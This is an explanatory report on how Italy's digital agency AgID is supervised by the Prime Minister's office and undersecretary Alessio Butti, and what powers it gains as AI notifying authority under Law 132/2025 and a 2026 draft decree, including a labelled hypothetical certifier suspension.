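# AgID under the Italian Prime Minister's office: government supervision, Alessio Butti and AI oversight

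## What AgID is and what government supervision of it means

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires every member state to have a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors the organisations ("notified bodies") that may certify high-risk AI systems, those that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The market surveillance authority inspects AI systems on the market and can order corrections or impose fines.

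Italy named its AI authorities in Law 132/2025 of 23 September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Under Article 20, the Agenzia per l'Italia digitale (AgID), the national digital agency, is the notifying authority, which vets the bodies that certify AI systems. AgID also has the task of promoting AI development. The Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN), the national cybersecurity agency, is the general market surveillance authority and Italy's single contact point for the EU institutions. The Bank of Italy and the regulators of securities markets (CONSOB) and insurance (IVASS) handle market surveillance in finance. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

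AgID and ACN both answer to the Presidency of the Council, the Italian Prime Minister's office, but in different ways. AgID is under its supervision (*vigilanza*), a term with a specific meaning in Italian administrative law.

### AgID's legal form

The government of Mario Monti created AgID in June 2012 with Decree-Law 83/2012, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Misure urgenti per la crescita del Paese* (2012). Articles 19 to 22 closed two older bodies, DigitPA and an agency for spreading innovation technologies, and moved their staff, money and contracts to AgID. The first paragraph of Article 19 puts AgID under the supervision of the Prime Minister or a minister the Prime Minister delegates. The second paragraph gives it autonomy in organisation, technical work and management. Articles 8 and 9 of Legislative Decree 300/1999, the general rules on Italian government agencies, apply to anything the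 decree does not regulate.

AgID's statute, its internal constitution, dates from a decree of 8 January 2014, the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Approvazione dello Statuto dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale* (2014), and AgID still cited it in an act of 2026. It makes AgID a legal person under public law with its own assets and accounts, subject to the Prime Minister's "direction and supervision" and to the control of the Court of Auditors (*Corte dei conti*). The statute also provided for a steering committee to set the agency's strategy, chaired by a representative of the Presidency, with seats for several ministries and for nominees of the regions and local authorities. A decree-law of 2021 abolished the committee. Since then AgID has had two organs, a director general and a board of auditors, with no collegiate body between the director general and the Prime Minister's office.

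The Prime Minister or the delegated minister appoints AgID's director general after a public selection, from candidates with proven qualifications in technological innovation. The term is three years, renewable by statute. Mario Nobile, an engineer, has held the post since March 2023. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary to whom the Prime Minister has delegated digital policy, signed the decree of 13 January 2026 that gave Nobile three more years.

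Neither AgID's founding law nor its statute has a clause on dismissal, so general law applies. Under Article 8(3) of Legislative Decree 300/1999 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Decreto legislativo 30 luglio 1999 n. 300*, 1999), the head of an agency is appointed under the rules for the head of a ministry department. AgID's statute also applies the public employment code, Legislative Decree 165/2001, to the agency and its staff. Article 21 of that code allows an administration to revoke a manager's post, in serious cases, for missing targets or disregarding directives. It is debatable how well this rule for career managers fits an agency head on a fixed term. If it does fit, those who appoint the director general can also remove them on these grounds, and AgID's own texts give the director general no special protection.

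The Prime Minister or the delegated minister must approve the budget, annual accounts and internal regulations that AgID's director general draws up. The Finance Ministry has a joint say over the accounting rules and the number of staff, which the founding law caps at 130. By 31 January each year, the director general must also propose a three-year agreement, updated yearly, that sets AgID's targets, expected results and state funding.

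A March 2026 decree from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri illustrates how government supervision of AgID works in practice. Butti approved AgID's 2025 budget on 9 May 2025, more than four months into the year, and its 2026 budget on 9 December 2025, both times after a favourable opinion from the Finance Ministry. In September 2025 he appointed AgID's board of auditors for three years, with a chair chosen by the Finance Ministry. The March decree itself only sets the auditors' pay and travel expenses (€17,400 a year for the chair and €13,920 for each of the others), but it still needed the signatures of both Butti and the finance minister.

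AgID is responsible for the three-year plan for information technology in the public administration, which the Prime Minister or the delegated minister approves, according to the preface to AgID's *Piano triennale per l'informatica nella Pubblica Amministrazione 2024-2026*. Changes to AgID's statute also need a decree from the Prime Minister or the delegated minister, who must first consult the public administration department. One small limit on this power is that the director general has to propose the change. This limit does not apply to changes made through legislation, such as the decree-law that abolished the steering committee.

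### What supervision consists of

Supervision is the set of legal powers that a government office holds over a public agency with its own management and budget. For agencies of AgID's type, Article 8(4)(d) of Legislative Decree 300/1999 sets the minimum content. The supervising minister:

- approves the agency's programmes, budgets and accounts, by methods that safeguard its autonomy;
- issues directives that state the objectives to reach;
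- obtains data and carries out inspections to check that the agency has followed its instructions;
- indicates, where needed, specific activities for the agency to undertake.

AgID's statute mentions direction and supervision but does not say what they include, so this list applies to AgID through the founding law's reference to the 1999 decree. The government reads the law the same way. Butti's directive on AgID's objectives for 2025 cites the second item on the list as its legal basis (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2025). The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *DPCM di approvazione del Piano Triennale 2024 2026 Aggiornamento 2026* (2025) lists a directive of this kind to AgID for every year from 2020 to 2025.

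A ministry has more control over its own offices than the Prime Minister's office has over AgID. A ministry department has no legal personality, and under Article 5 of the 1999 decree its head carries out the minister's directions, distributes staff and money among the offices below, and directs and controls them. No one in the Prime Minister's office can do that inside AgID, whose decisions are its own acts and whose director general assigns the managers' posts, runs the spending and legally represents the agency.

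The gap is narrower than the word "autonomy" suggests, though. The head of an agency is appointed under the same rules as the head of a department and is responsible for achieving results that the minister sets. The agency has budget freedom only within a fund in the minister's own budget. Nobile (2024), *Audizione dell'Ing. Mario Nobile, Direttore Generale dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale*, written testimony to a parliamentary committee, describes AgID as a "technical agency of the Presidency of the Council".

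Unlike AgID, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, is independent, and no minister supervises it or sets its annual objectives. Each chamber of Parliament elects two of its four members for a single seven-year term. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and they can be removed early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for holding office. Law 132/2025 does not change the Garante's powers.

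The last item on the list above, Article 8(4)(d4) of Legislative Decree 300/1999, allows the supervisor to give instructions about particular pieces of work. As worded, it could let Butti tell AgID to review a certain notified body, or to have an application procedure ready by a certain date. But it covers only activities, and nothing on the list lets the supervisor accept or reject a certifier in AgID's place or decide the result of an assessment in advance. Article 8(2) also subjects agencies to the general division between political direction and management, now in Articles 4 and 14 of the public employment code, under which ministers set objectives and priorities but may not revoke, rewrite or take over decisions that belong to managers.

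The better reading is that the government can bring a case to AgID's attention but cannot lawfully decide it. This is an inference, because no provision in AgID's founding law or statute expressly forbids an instruction about a single designation, whereas the GDPR expressly forbids such instructions to the Garante. A request to "review" one named certifier may also carry a fairly clear hint about the desired outcome when it comes from the person who approves AgID's budget and signs the director general's renewal. Any firmer barrier would have to come from elsewhere, above all from the AI Act's rules on independence.

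### The chain of control

The Prime Minister holds the supervisory powers over AgID by law, and the office has gained other digital powers over time. From January 2020 the Prime Minister took over the functions of a former special commissioner for the digital agenda, and the same reform moved the platform for electronic payments to public bodies from AgID to the Presidency (decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2019). AgID can therefore lose a task to its own supervisor, at least where Parliament agrees.

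A decree of 25 November 2022 delegated to Butti the Prime Minister's functions in technological innovation and digital transformation, expressly including those that concern AgID. The founding law refers to a delegated "minister", but Butti is an undersecretary, a junior member of the government. He exercises the Prime Minister's powers by delegation, and he signed the March 2026 decree under the words "for the President of the Council of Ministers".

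Butti in turn relies on the Department for Digital Transformation, the part of the Presidency that makes digital and AI policy. Neither the founding law nor the statute gives the Department supervisory powers of its own, but under the 2025 directive it helps Butti monitor whether AgID meets its objectives, and AgID must work in "close and constant" liaison with it. The Department also receives AgID documents such as the 2024 accounts, which Nobile adopted on 28 April 2025 and AgID sent the next day, according to a later decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri.

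The statute makes AgID's director general responsible for carrying out the directives, and requires a report on the agency's activity every six months to the Prime Minister or the delegate. The 2025 directive also uses this report to check progress on its objectives, so Butti receives one document covering both how AgID is running and how far it has done what he asked.

### ACN's separate line to the Prime Minister

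ACN is younger than AgID and closer to the centre of government. Decree-Law 82/2021 created it in June 2021 and gave the Prime Minister alone high direction of, and general responsibility for, cybersecurity policy. The Prime Minister also appoints and removes ACN's director general, after a decision of the Council of Ministers. This removal power is explicit, whereas the equivalent power over AgID has to be pieced together.

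The Prime Minister may delegate the functions that the decree does not reserve, but only to the Delegated Authority, the member of the government who oversees the intelligence services. Article 3 of the consolidated text in Certifico's *DL 14 giugno 2021 n. 82* (2024) lets the Prime Minister take back some or all of these functions at any time. In 2022, Giorgia Meloni delegated responsibility for security and cybersecurity to Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary who acts as secretary to the Council of Ministers.

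Butti has no formal power to supervise ACN. His 2022 delegation covers AgID, and the 2021 decree assigns delegated powers over cybersecurity to a different office. Law 132/2025 also separates the two roles. Article 19(6) lists the delegate for cybersecurity and the delegate for digital transition as separate members of a committee of ministers for digital innovation and AI. Article 10 requires the agreement of both before the health minister can regulate certain AI tools in medicine.

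Butti has a voice in policy through two committees. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82* (2021) sets up an interministerial committee that advises on cybersecurity policy, makes proposals and monitors how the policy is carried out, and the minister delegated for digital innovation is a member. The head of Butti's Department also sits with the directors general of AgID and ACN on the Coordination Committee that Law 132/2025 created for the AI authorities. These seats do not let Butti approve ACN's budget, set its yearly objectives or choose its head.

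The wording of Article 19(4) of Law 132/2025 shows the difference. The Presidency's digital office monitors the national AI strategy "making use of" AgID, and "in agreement with" ACN on matters within ACN's competence.

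## Alessio Butti's role and his statements on AgID and ACN

Alessio Butti is a senator for Fratelli d'Italia, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, and became an undersecretary at the Presidency of the Council on 31 October 2022. He heads no ministry and uses powers that Meloni delegated to him by decree on 25 November 2022.

### The powers delegated to him

The Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022) published the decree on 6 December. Article 1 lets Butti direct, coordinate and supervise work on technological innovation, the digital agenda, broadband and the digitalisation of public bodies, and promote initiatives in these fields, including legislation. AI appears once, alongside blockchain and quantum technologies, in a list of emerging technologies he is to promote. A later decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), dated 6 May, describes the same delegation as covering "in particular"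 the Prime Minister's functions on AI. The 2022 text has no such phrase, but its wording is broad enough to support that reading.

The third paragraph of Article 1 gives Butti the Prime Minister's functions relating to AgID without listing or limiting them. This is the legal basis for his supervision of the agency. The decree gives him much less authority over cybersecurity. He collaborates with the competent authorities and has a joint say in how the Presidency applies a 2019 law on protecting critical networks.

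He can also, on his signature alone, set up study commissions and working groups, choose the Presidency's representatives on outside bodies that deal with digital matters, and give the Prime Minister's consent to other administrations' digital measures when they require it. He also represents the Italian government in international and European forums on technology.

Butti cannot adopt the national AI strategy alone. Under Article 19 of Law 132/2025, his Department drafts it in agreement with AgID and ACN, after consulting the ministers for enterprise, for universities and research, and for defence. The Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition (CITD) must then approve it, at least every two years. He holds the Prime Minister's functions relating to that committee, but the strategy needs the approval of the committee as a whole.

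Bills and legislative decrees go to the Council of Ministers, which consists of the Prime Minister and the ministers. Butti is an undersecretary and not a member, so he can prepare AI legislation but needs the Council to adopt it. The Prime Minister can also change or withdraw the powers delegated to him.

### From the strategy committee to Law 132/2025

Butti's part in Italy's AI legislation began with a committee of experts, set up by a decree of 13 October 2023 to support him directly in preparing a new AI strategy. The CITD had decided that July to revise the existing AI programme for 2022–2024. Butti attended the committee's presentation to the foreign press in Rome on 9 November, which AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) announced as the start of the committee's work.

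According to AgID's press release on the finished 2024–2026 strategy, the agency ran the committee's technical secretariat, which helped organise the work and draft the documents. In the same release, Butti said the strategy "is supporting the Government's activity" in defining national AI law. In October 2025 he told Astorri, in the il Giornale interview *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, that the committee's work "in good part" entered the bill.

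Creatori di futuro's *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro* partly supports Butti's account. It reports that the bill drew on the work of two commissions at the Prime Minister's office, and that Butti was the one who wanted the commission on strategy. He did not tell il Giornale which provisions came from the experts, so it is unclear from his remark whether they helped choose AgID and ACN. In the same interview he called that choice political, which suggests that the government made it.

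The government settled on AgID and ACN before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Prime Minister's office announced a bill at the start of March 2024, and the Council of Ministers approved one in late April, after weeks of work between ministries. Article 18 of the original version named AgID for notification and ACN for market surveillance, as Rabitti and Bassan (2025) note in *L'applicazione dell'AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore*.

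Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented the bill to Parliament (Camera dei deputati, 2025). The Senate approved it on 20 March 2025, with changes that followed a detailed opinion from the European Commission (Agrati, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, 2025). Butti represented the government when committees of the Chamber, the lower house, examined the bill. The Chamber amended it again and passed it on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The opposition Democratic Party voted against it. Its deputies set out their objections in *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025), and its title criticises the lack of resources, labour protection and security for sensitive data.

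The bill then returned to the Senate for a third reading. When senators debated it on 17 September, Article 20 still named AgID and ACN, and it also preserved the powers of Agcom, the communications regulator (Senato della Repubblica, 2025).

In the Chamber, Butti mainly argued that Italian law should stay aligned with the AI Act. On 28 May 2025 the committees debated an opposition amendment to define "AI bias". According to the Chamber's record, Butti opposed it, arguing that the AI Act has no such definition and that scientists had repeatedly found a single definition practically impossible. He agreed that the quality of the data behind AI systems needed attention. Emma Pavanelli of the Five Star Movement replied that the government had just opposed her amendment to bring the bill's definition of an AI system into line with the AI Act. The committees rejected both amendments.

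That session dealt with the bill's definitions and general principles, so Butti's remarks did not touch on AgID or ACN. On 16 April, with Butti present, Anna Ascani of the Democratic Party had objected that the two agencies were not independent. The reply recorded in the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025) came from Salvatore Deidda, who chaired one of the committees, rather than from Butti. Deidda argued that people with clear political backgrounds often sit on "independent" authorities too, and that creating new authorities would be inadvisable. These arguments are close to the government's position.

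### The 2026 decrees and the new strategy

Law 132/2025 left much of the detail to legislative decrees. The Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two of these on 10 June 2026, including the draft powers decree. In *Artificial intelligence and work*, published in the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Fotina attributes the governance framework to the Department for Digital Transformation. If that is right, the office that helps Butti supervise AgID also designed the rules on AgID's powers as an AI authority.

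His Department could not act alone, however. The text on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of AI systems with exemptions from normal rules, was revised until the end to coordinate it with a financial technology programme under the Ministry of the Economy. The decrees also had to go before parliamentary committees and the Joint Conference, where the state meets the regions and local authorities.

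Butti has more control over the next national strategy. On 10 February 2026, he wrote to Meloni that the 2024–2026 strategy needed updating and asked for names of experts. He then asked the ministers for enterprise, universities and defence to nominate one person each. On 6 May, he signed a decree on the Prime Minister's behalf creating a 13-member committee to update the strategy for 2026–2028. It is also officially called a "coordination committee", but it is separate from the Coordination Committee of the AI authorities under Article 20.

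The members are unpaid and work directly under Butti, and official secrecy covers their proceedings. Gianluigi Greco, who led the previous committee, coordinates the group. It may operate until 31 January 2027, after which Butti can reactivate it on his own initiative and give it new topics.

AgID's role in this work has shrunk. In 2023 AgID hosted the technical secretariat, and AgID's director general set its rules. In 2026 the head of Butti's Department sets up the secretariat, and AgID and ACN only send representatives. Neither agency is among the 13 members, although the law requires both to agree to the strategy.

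Fotina notes that several objectives of the previous strategy "have remained on paper", and that the next government will have to carry out the new one. So Butti's influence is easier to see in the strategy's drafting than in its results.

### His statements on the two agencies

Butti's early public remarks presented AgID mainly as a partner in AI policy. His Department and the agency organised a conference in Rome on 12 March 2024, while the bill was being prepared. In AgID's announcement, *L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia* (2024), he spoke of "a constructive exchange of ideas and projects" on the future of AI in Italy. The statement is about promoting AI and does not discuss who should supervise it.

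After Parliament passed the law, Butti defended its rules in more detail. In Da Rold's interview *Butti*, which the weekly Panorama published on 1 October 2025, he promised companies "certain rules, predictable timescales, defined responsibilities". The article also describes ACN's inspection powers and AgID's role in notifications and safe testing, but in the journalist's words rather than Butti's.

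Nine days later, on the day the law took effect, il Giornale asked Butti why the government had chosen AgID and ACN over other bodies. He gave Astorri his fullest explanation so far, saying it was "a political choice" to appoint "two agencies within the Presidency with specific expertise".

In June 2026 Butti presented the system as an achievement. When the Council of Ministers approved the two decrees on 10 June, he said that AI "serves the Republic and does not replace the Republic". *Intelligenza artificiale, il governo vara la cornice italiana* (Meta, 2026) also quotes him calling the decrees a leap in quality in the government's policy. On 26 June he told Il Riformista that the EU had named Italy as "the first to have built a national governance" of AI (Caruso, 2026, *Butti e l'Italia che progredisce nel segno dell'IA*). Being first concerns speed, so this claim does not answer Ascani's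 objection, which was about the kind of body Italy had chosen.

### His reasons for choosing existing agencies

Butti's answer to il Giornale in October 2025 contains four reasons for relying on AgID and ACN:

1. **They are part of the Presidency.** He presented the agencies' place within the Prime Minister's office as part of the political choice.
2. **They already have relevant expertise.** AgID, he said, "already deals with implementing AI in the public administration", and ACN deals with cybersecurity.
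3. **The division of work stays the same.** Other authorities, such as Agcom, "keep their cross-cutting powers", while AgID and ACN continue their existing work and do more on AI.
4. **Spain did something similar.** Spain made "an analogous choice", he said, though by creating a dedicated agency.

The second reason is the most practical, but it applies better to ACN than to AgID. ACN already inspects networks and imposes penalties under cybersecurity law, which is close to what a market surveillance authority does. AgID has helped public bodies use AI, which is useful background but different work from judging whether a certification body is competent and free of conflicts of interest.

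Spain also gave AI supervision to a government agency, so the comparison supports that part of the Italian decision. It does not support using existing agencies, because Spain created a new one for the purpose.

Butti treated the agencies' closeness to the Presidency as a qualification for the role, while Ascani had seen it as the main defect. His four reasons did not include independence, and he did not explain in that answer how the agencies would resist political pressure or why a new independent authority would work less well.

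Butti prefers existing bodies but is willing to create a new one where he sees a need. On 25 June 2026 he said that the government was working on a "data agency" to guarantee sovereignty, according to Zazoom's *Tech sottosegretario Butti* (2026), a short summary of a report by quotidiano.net. The summary links the plan to the security and quality of national data and does not suggest that the agency would take over AI supervision from AgID or ACN.

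In November 2026 Butti returned to the approach he had preferred for AI supervision, which was to leave the task with an existing office and have the Presidency coordinate. When an interviewer asked whether a central authority would issue permits for data centres, he replied that the authority responsible for environmental permits already handles the procedure. He wanted common criteria and coordination between the Presidency and the ministries for enterprise and the environment.

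### Promoting an AI industry and setting its limits

Butti presents regulation as a way of helping Italian companies. In Panorama he dismissed critics who saw only red tape in the AI law and said that "there was a need for boundaries here", because both the risks and the potential were enormous. He also called the rules "an enabler, not a dead weight" and said they would reduce risk, guide investment and help small firms get from prototype to market.

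Butti told il Giornale in October 2025 that €1 billion, partly managed by the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, would go mainly to young Italian start-ups and help create a "national champion" in AI. He added that the government was considering a guarantee fund solely for AI. The €1 billion is not limited to AI, however, as the Chamber's summary of the bill describes investments of up to that amount in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technologies or telecommunications.

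Butti's proposals on data centres combine support with limits. In il Giornale's *Alessio Butti* (2026), an interview of 11 November, he suggested three classes of facility. Class A would cover everyday digital services such as email and streaming. Class B would run trained AI models, for example to analyse a hospital's scans. Class C would train large models and support the most advanced supercomputing. He wants Italy to grow in Class C so that its companies and researchers can develop their own models.

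Developers would have to explain what they will compute, who will control the data, how much capacity they will reserve for Italian research and how they will manage the environmental impact. A company that reserves electricity would have to meet "verifiable milestones" or risk losing the reservation. Butti justified these conditions by pointing to the rise in requests to connect to the grid, from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 100 in August 2026. He did not want purely commercial content to take power from health care, security or transport. These were proposals for a wider law on data centres, which the Senate was still examining.

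By the end of that month he was putting less emphasis on new rules. At an event held by the news agency Adnkronos on 26 November 2026, he warned that rules may become obsolete before anyone approves them and summed up his approach as "fewer rules, more vision", according to La Provincia Pavese's *Butti*. The warning also applies to the government's own decrees. Fotina had reported in June that some observers thought Italy was moving too early, because the EU planned to postpone its high-risk AI rules to between December 2027 and August 2028 and the Italian texts might soon need updating.

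The change is one of tone more than of policy, since he was still proposing conditions for data centres two weeks earlier.

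## Where the government can influence AgID's AI work

Law 132/2025 designates AgID as notifying authority, but the details of what it may do and who may steer it are in the draft powers decree.

### The status of the draft powers decree

The Consiglio dei Ministri gave the decree preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, and the press release summary begins with training (Consiglio dei Ministri, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, 2026). On 3 July Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, sent the text to the Senate, where it became Government Act 421 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). It has 51 articles, and Articles 2 to 34 deal with the AI authorities.

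In his covering letter, Ciriani asked the committees to treat the draft as urgent, although AgID, ACN, the Garante and the Joint Conference had not yet given their opinions. He promised to forward these later. Parliament therefore received the draft rules on AgID's powers before AgID had given its formal opinion. The preamble already lists all four opinions as obtained, presumably because the government wrote it as it would appear in the final decree.

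Some of the missing opinions followed within weeks. The Conferenza Unificata's *Parere, ai sensi dell'articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025* (2026) dates from an extraordinary session on 20 July, and the Garante Privacy's opinion (2026) from 29 July. The same day, the Chamber's transport and productive activities committees gave a favourable opinion with observations, according to ANCE, the builders' association, which had spoken at a hearing a week earlier. ANCE's account of the opinion stresses support for small firms and for European Digital Innovation Hubs, which help companies adopt digital technology.

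Parliament had given the government twelve months to adopt the decree, until 10 October 2026. Law 234/2012, the general law on applying EU rules in Italy, extends such a deadline by three months if the committees' time to give an opinion ends after the deadline or less than thirty days before it. The committees normally have forty days, which for a draft sent on 3 July ended in mid-August, so by that count the extension did not apply.

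Final adoption is unconfirmed, so the articles discussed below come from the July draft, and any final text may differ. If the government missed the deadline, it would need a new mandate from Parliament or an ordinary law. AgID would still be the notifying authority, because Law 132/2025 names it and the AI Act applies directly. However, it would lack the national rules on fines and procedure.

### What AgID may do

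A company that wants to certify high-risk AI systems applies to AgID, which checks its competence, independence and freedom from conflicts of interest. If AgID is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Under Article 30 of the AI Act, the company may start work only if neither the Commission nor any of those states objects in time. They have two weeks to object if the company holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence.

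Article 4 of the draft confirms AgID in this role and Article 13 sets out its powers. AgID writes and applies the procedures for assessing, designating and notifying certifiers. It monitors them continuously through periodic and special audits, and checks the subsidiaries and subcontractors they use. If it finds failings, it must hear the certifier and can then begin proceedings to limit, suspend or withdraw the designation. It may also adopt rules implementing the decree and the AI Act within its field.

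AgID may use Accredia, the national accreditation body, to assess and monitor certifiers rather than do all the technical work itself. This could matter a good deal for an agency of its size.

Article 20 lets AgID impose two kinds of fine. The first is for certifiers that breach their obligations. The AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for this, but Article 23 of the draft sets a lower Italian maximum of €3 million or 1.5%, whichever is higher. The second is for anyone who gives false or misleading information to a certifier or an authority, and the maximum is €7.5 million or 1% in both texts. Article 20 refers to the EU provisions without mentioning the lower Italian figure, but the specific national limit probably applies.

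In minor cases, instead of fining the certifier, AgID can order it to correct the breach or, if the breach has already ended, publish a statement naming the certifier. If the certifier ignores an order, AgID fines it and can increase the fine by up to a third, as long as the total stays under the ceiling.

Articles 4, 13 and 20 give the Prime Minister's office no part in these decisions. Its formal influence comes through other provisions, in addition to Butti's ordinary supervision of AgID.

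### The national AI strategy

The national AI strategy under Article 19 of Law 132/2025 is the government's broadest way to influence AgID's AI work. It guides research, incentives for industry, and public bodies' work on AI. Butti's Department drafts it and a committee of ministers approves it, so the government can use it to set priorities for AgID, such as faster procedures for small companies or more help for a particular industry.

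The strategy covers only general policy, not decisions on individual companies' applications. A certifier that fails the AI Act's requirements remains ineligible even if the strategy favours its sector.

The Department needs AgID's agreement to the draft, which gives the agency some formal protection. But the director general, who would have to refuse that agreement, works to yearly objectives set by Butti, the head of the same policy structure. The requirement is therefore more useful for correcting technical mistakes than for resisting a political priority.

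### The Coordination Committee

The Coordination Committee brings the government closer to AgID's daily work. Its three members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the Department for Digital Transformation, according to a Senate committee's opinion on the bill. The Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS take part when the Committee discusses matters within their remit. Article 12 of the draft leaves the powers of the Garante and Agcom unchanged.

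The two agencies have a majority, but Article 12 has no voting rule, and both directors general owe their posts to the Prime Minister's office. The agencies are therefore unlikely to disagree openly with the Department.

Under Article 12, the Committee may give common directions on the agreements that AgID, ACN and other authorities make to share information and work together, and on their guidelines, recommendations and good practices. AgID and ACN must also tell the Committee when they conclude such agreements and, in some cases, when they start negotiating them.

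Both subjects are general. The list does not include designations, audits, suspensions, fines or the binding rules that AgID may adopt under Article 13. The government's explanatory report describes the Committee's purpose more broadly, as ensuring uniform direction and operational coordination in how the authorities carry out their functions. That description could lead the Committee to discuss individual certifiers, but an explanatory report cannot add a power that the article leaves out.

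The Committee has a stronger role in the regulatory sandbox that AgID and ACN are to run jointly. Article 27 lets it set the scheme's strategy and priorities and the order in which companies are selected, while respecting broad and equal access. A separate operational group, with equal numbers of members from AgID and ACN, checks applications, chooses the projects and approves the trial plans.

This is the closest the draft comes to giving a say over particular companies to a body that includes a government official. "Order of selection" could mean an order of categories, such as start-ups before large firms, which would still be general policy. It could also mean a ranked list of applicants, in which case the head of Butti's Department would help decide which company goes first. The operational group's separate power to choose projects favours the first reading.

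A place in the sandbox can speed up the assessment of a company's system, because Article 57 of the AI Act requires certifiers and market surveillance authorities to take the company's sandbox results positively into account. The Committee could therefore affect how soon a company reaches the market without intervening in AgID's decisions on certifiers.

AgID and ACN must also send their annual reports on the sandbox to the Presidency of the Council through the Committee, partly so that the government can consider changes to the law.

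### Who writes the procedures

The draft gives AgID more procedural freedom than ACN. AgID defines its own rules for designating certifiers and, under Article 24, sets the procedure and time limits for its fines in its own regulation. Under Article 15, the Prime Minister is to set by decree, on ACN's proposal, how ACN uses its inspection powers and takes corrective measures against AI systems.

A Prime Minister's decree of this kind contains general rules, so it does not let the Prime Minister order or cancel a particular inspection. It could still affect cases indirectly, for example by requiring extra steps before an unannounced visit.

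It is unclear from Article 24 whether AgID's regulation on fines is one of the internal regulations that need Butti's approval. It probably is not, since it concerns outside companies rather than AgID's organisation. If Butti's office decided that it was, the office could delay the regulation or ask for changes, and AgID would find it hard to fine anyone in the meantime.

The Prime Minister also has a rule-making role in some sandboxes. Article 30 provides for decrees, proposed by AgID and ACN, on trials of AI with both civilian and military uses, AI for the courts, and regional or local sandboxes.

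### Money and staff

Article 51 of the draft forbids new costs to the public budget, so AgID must take on its AI work with the staff and money it already has. The government's technical report, *Bozza D.lgs. IA autorita formazione lavoro Relazione tecnica* (2026), justifies the same rule for ACN by citing steady growth in the agency's funding and specialised staff since 2021. It adds that ACN's staff can reach 669 in 2026, about five times the cap of 130 in AgID's founding law. ACN does much more than supervise AI, so these figures do not compare the two agencies' AI teams, but they suggest that AgID is less able to reassign staff to a new task.

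The draft gives AgID two sources of money for this work, including charges that certifiers pay based on the actual cost of checking whether they still meet the requirements. Article 13 does not mention the cost of assessing new applicants, which is likely to be AgID's main task at first.

Income from AgID's fines goes to the state budget, and the finance minister must then assign the full amount to AgID by decree. AgID is to use the money first for its work under the decree. The minister cannot lawfully withhold any of the money but can delay its release.

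The government's control over AgID's funding affects how many audits the agency can carry out and how quickly, but it does not determine their findings. A staff shortage could still benefit particular companies, even if no one in government intended it, because AgID would have to choose which certifiers to examine and a weak one might go unchecked for longer.

### A hypothetical suspension

Suppose that in 2028 AgID audits Certa, an invented Milan company that it has designated to certify facial recognition systems. The auditors find that Certa's assessors own shares in one of its clients, and AgID decides to suspend the designation. The table shows how the case would proceed under the draft decree and Article 36 of the AI Act.

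| Step | Who decides | Who may be informed or consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a special audit | AgID | ACN may pass on information, Accredia may help, and Butti may ask AgID to look into the matter |
| Finding a breach | AgID | Certa must have the chance to answer the objections |
| Suspending the designation | AgID | AgID immediately informs the Commission and the other member states; Certa informs the companies affected within ten days |
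| Dealing with existing certificates | AgID decides which ones Certa should not have issued and orders it to suspend or withdraw them | AgID reports to the Commission and the other member states within three months |
| Imposing a fine, if justified | AgID | AgID informs ACN and publishes an extract of the decision |
| Hearing an appeal | The courts | AgID informs ACN of any court case over the fine |

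The draft does not require AgID to tell the Prime Minister's office or the Coordination Committee about the case at any step. Butti could still learn of it by asking AgID for data or reading its six-monthly report.

As supervisor, he could ask for the audit but not decide its outcome. A harder case would be a request for an update the day before the decision, when one of Certa's clients was an Italian company the government hoped to turn into a national champion. The request would be formally lawful, and it would be difficult to prove that it had changed the outcome.

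The Commission has a stronger position than the Italian government in such a case. Under Article 37 of the AI Act, it can investigate a certifier's competence and ask the member state to act. If the member state does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself, so it could act if political pressure led AgID to leave Certa's designation in place.

The draft's articles on AgID don't specify a court for appeals, so general law applies. Certa would challenge the suspension in the administrative courts, most likely the regional administrative court of Lazio, with a further appeal to the Council of State. It could ask the court to freeze the suspension until judgment. A challenge to the fine would probably go to an ordinary civil court, because Article 24 applies Law 689/1981, the general law on administrative penalties, wherever the draft has no rule. Certa could therefore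 end up with two cases before different judges over the same facts.

The draft does not provide for an appeal to Butti or the Prime Minister. Certa could use the old extraordinary appeal to the President of the Republic instead of going to the administrative court. A ministry prepares the file for that appeal, but the Council of State's opinion is binding.

### When the powers will matter

The AI Act's rules on notifying authorities and certifiers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the duties that create most of the demand for certificates start much later. An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products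 already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The amendment took effect 24 days after Ciriani sent the draft decree to Parliament.

Demand for outside certifiers will also be limited, because the developers of most listed high-risk AI systems check their own compliance under Article 43 of the AI Act. Outside certifiers are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already require independent certification.

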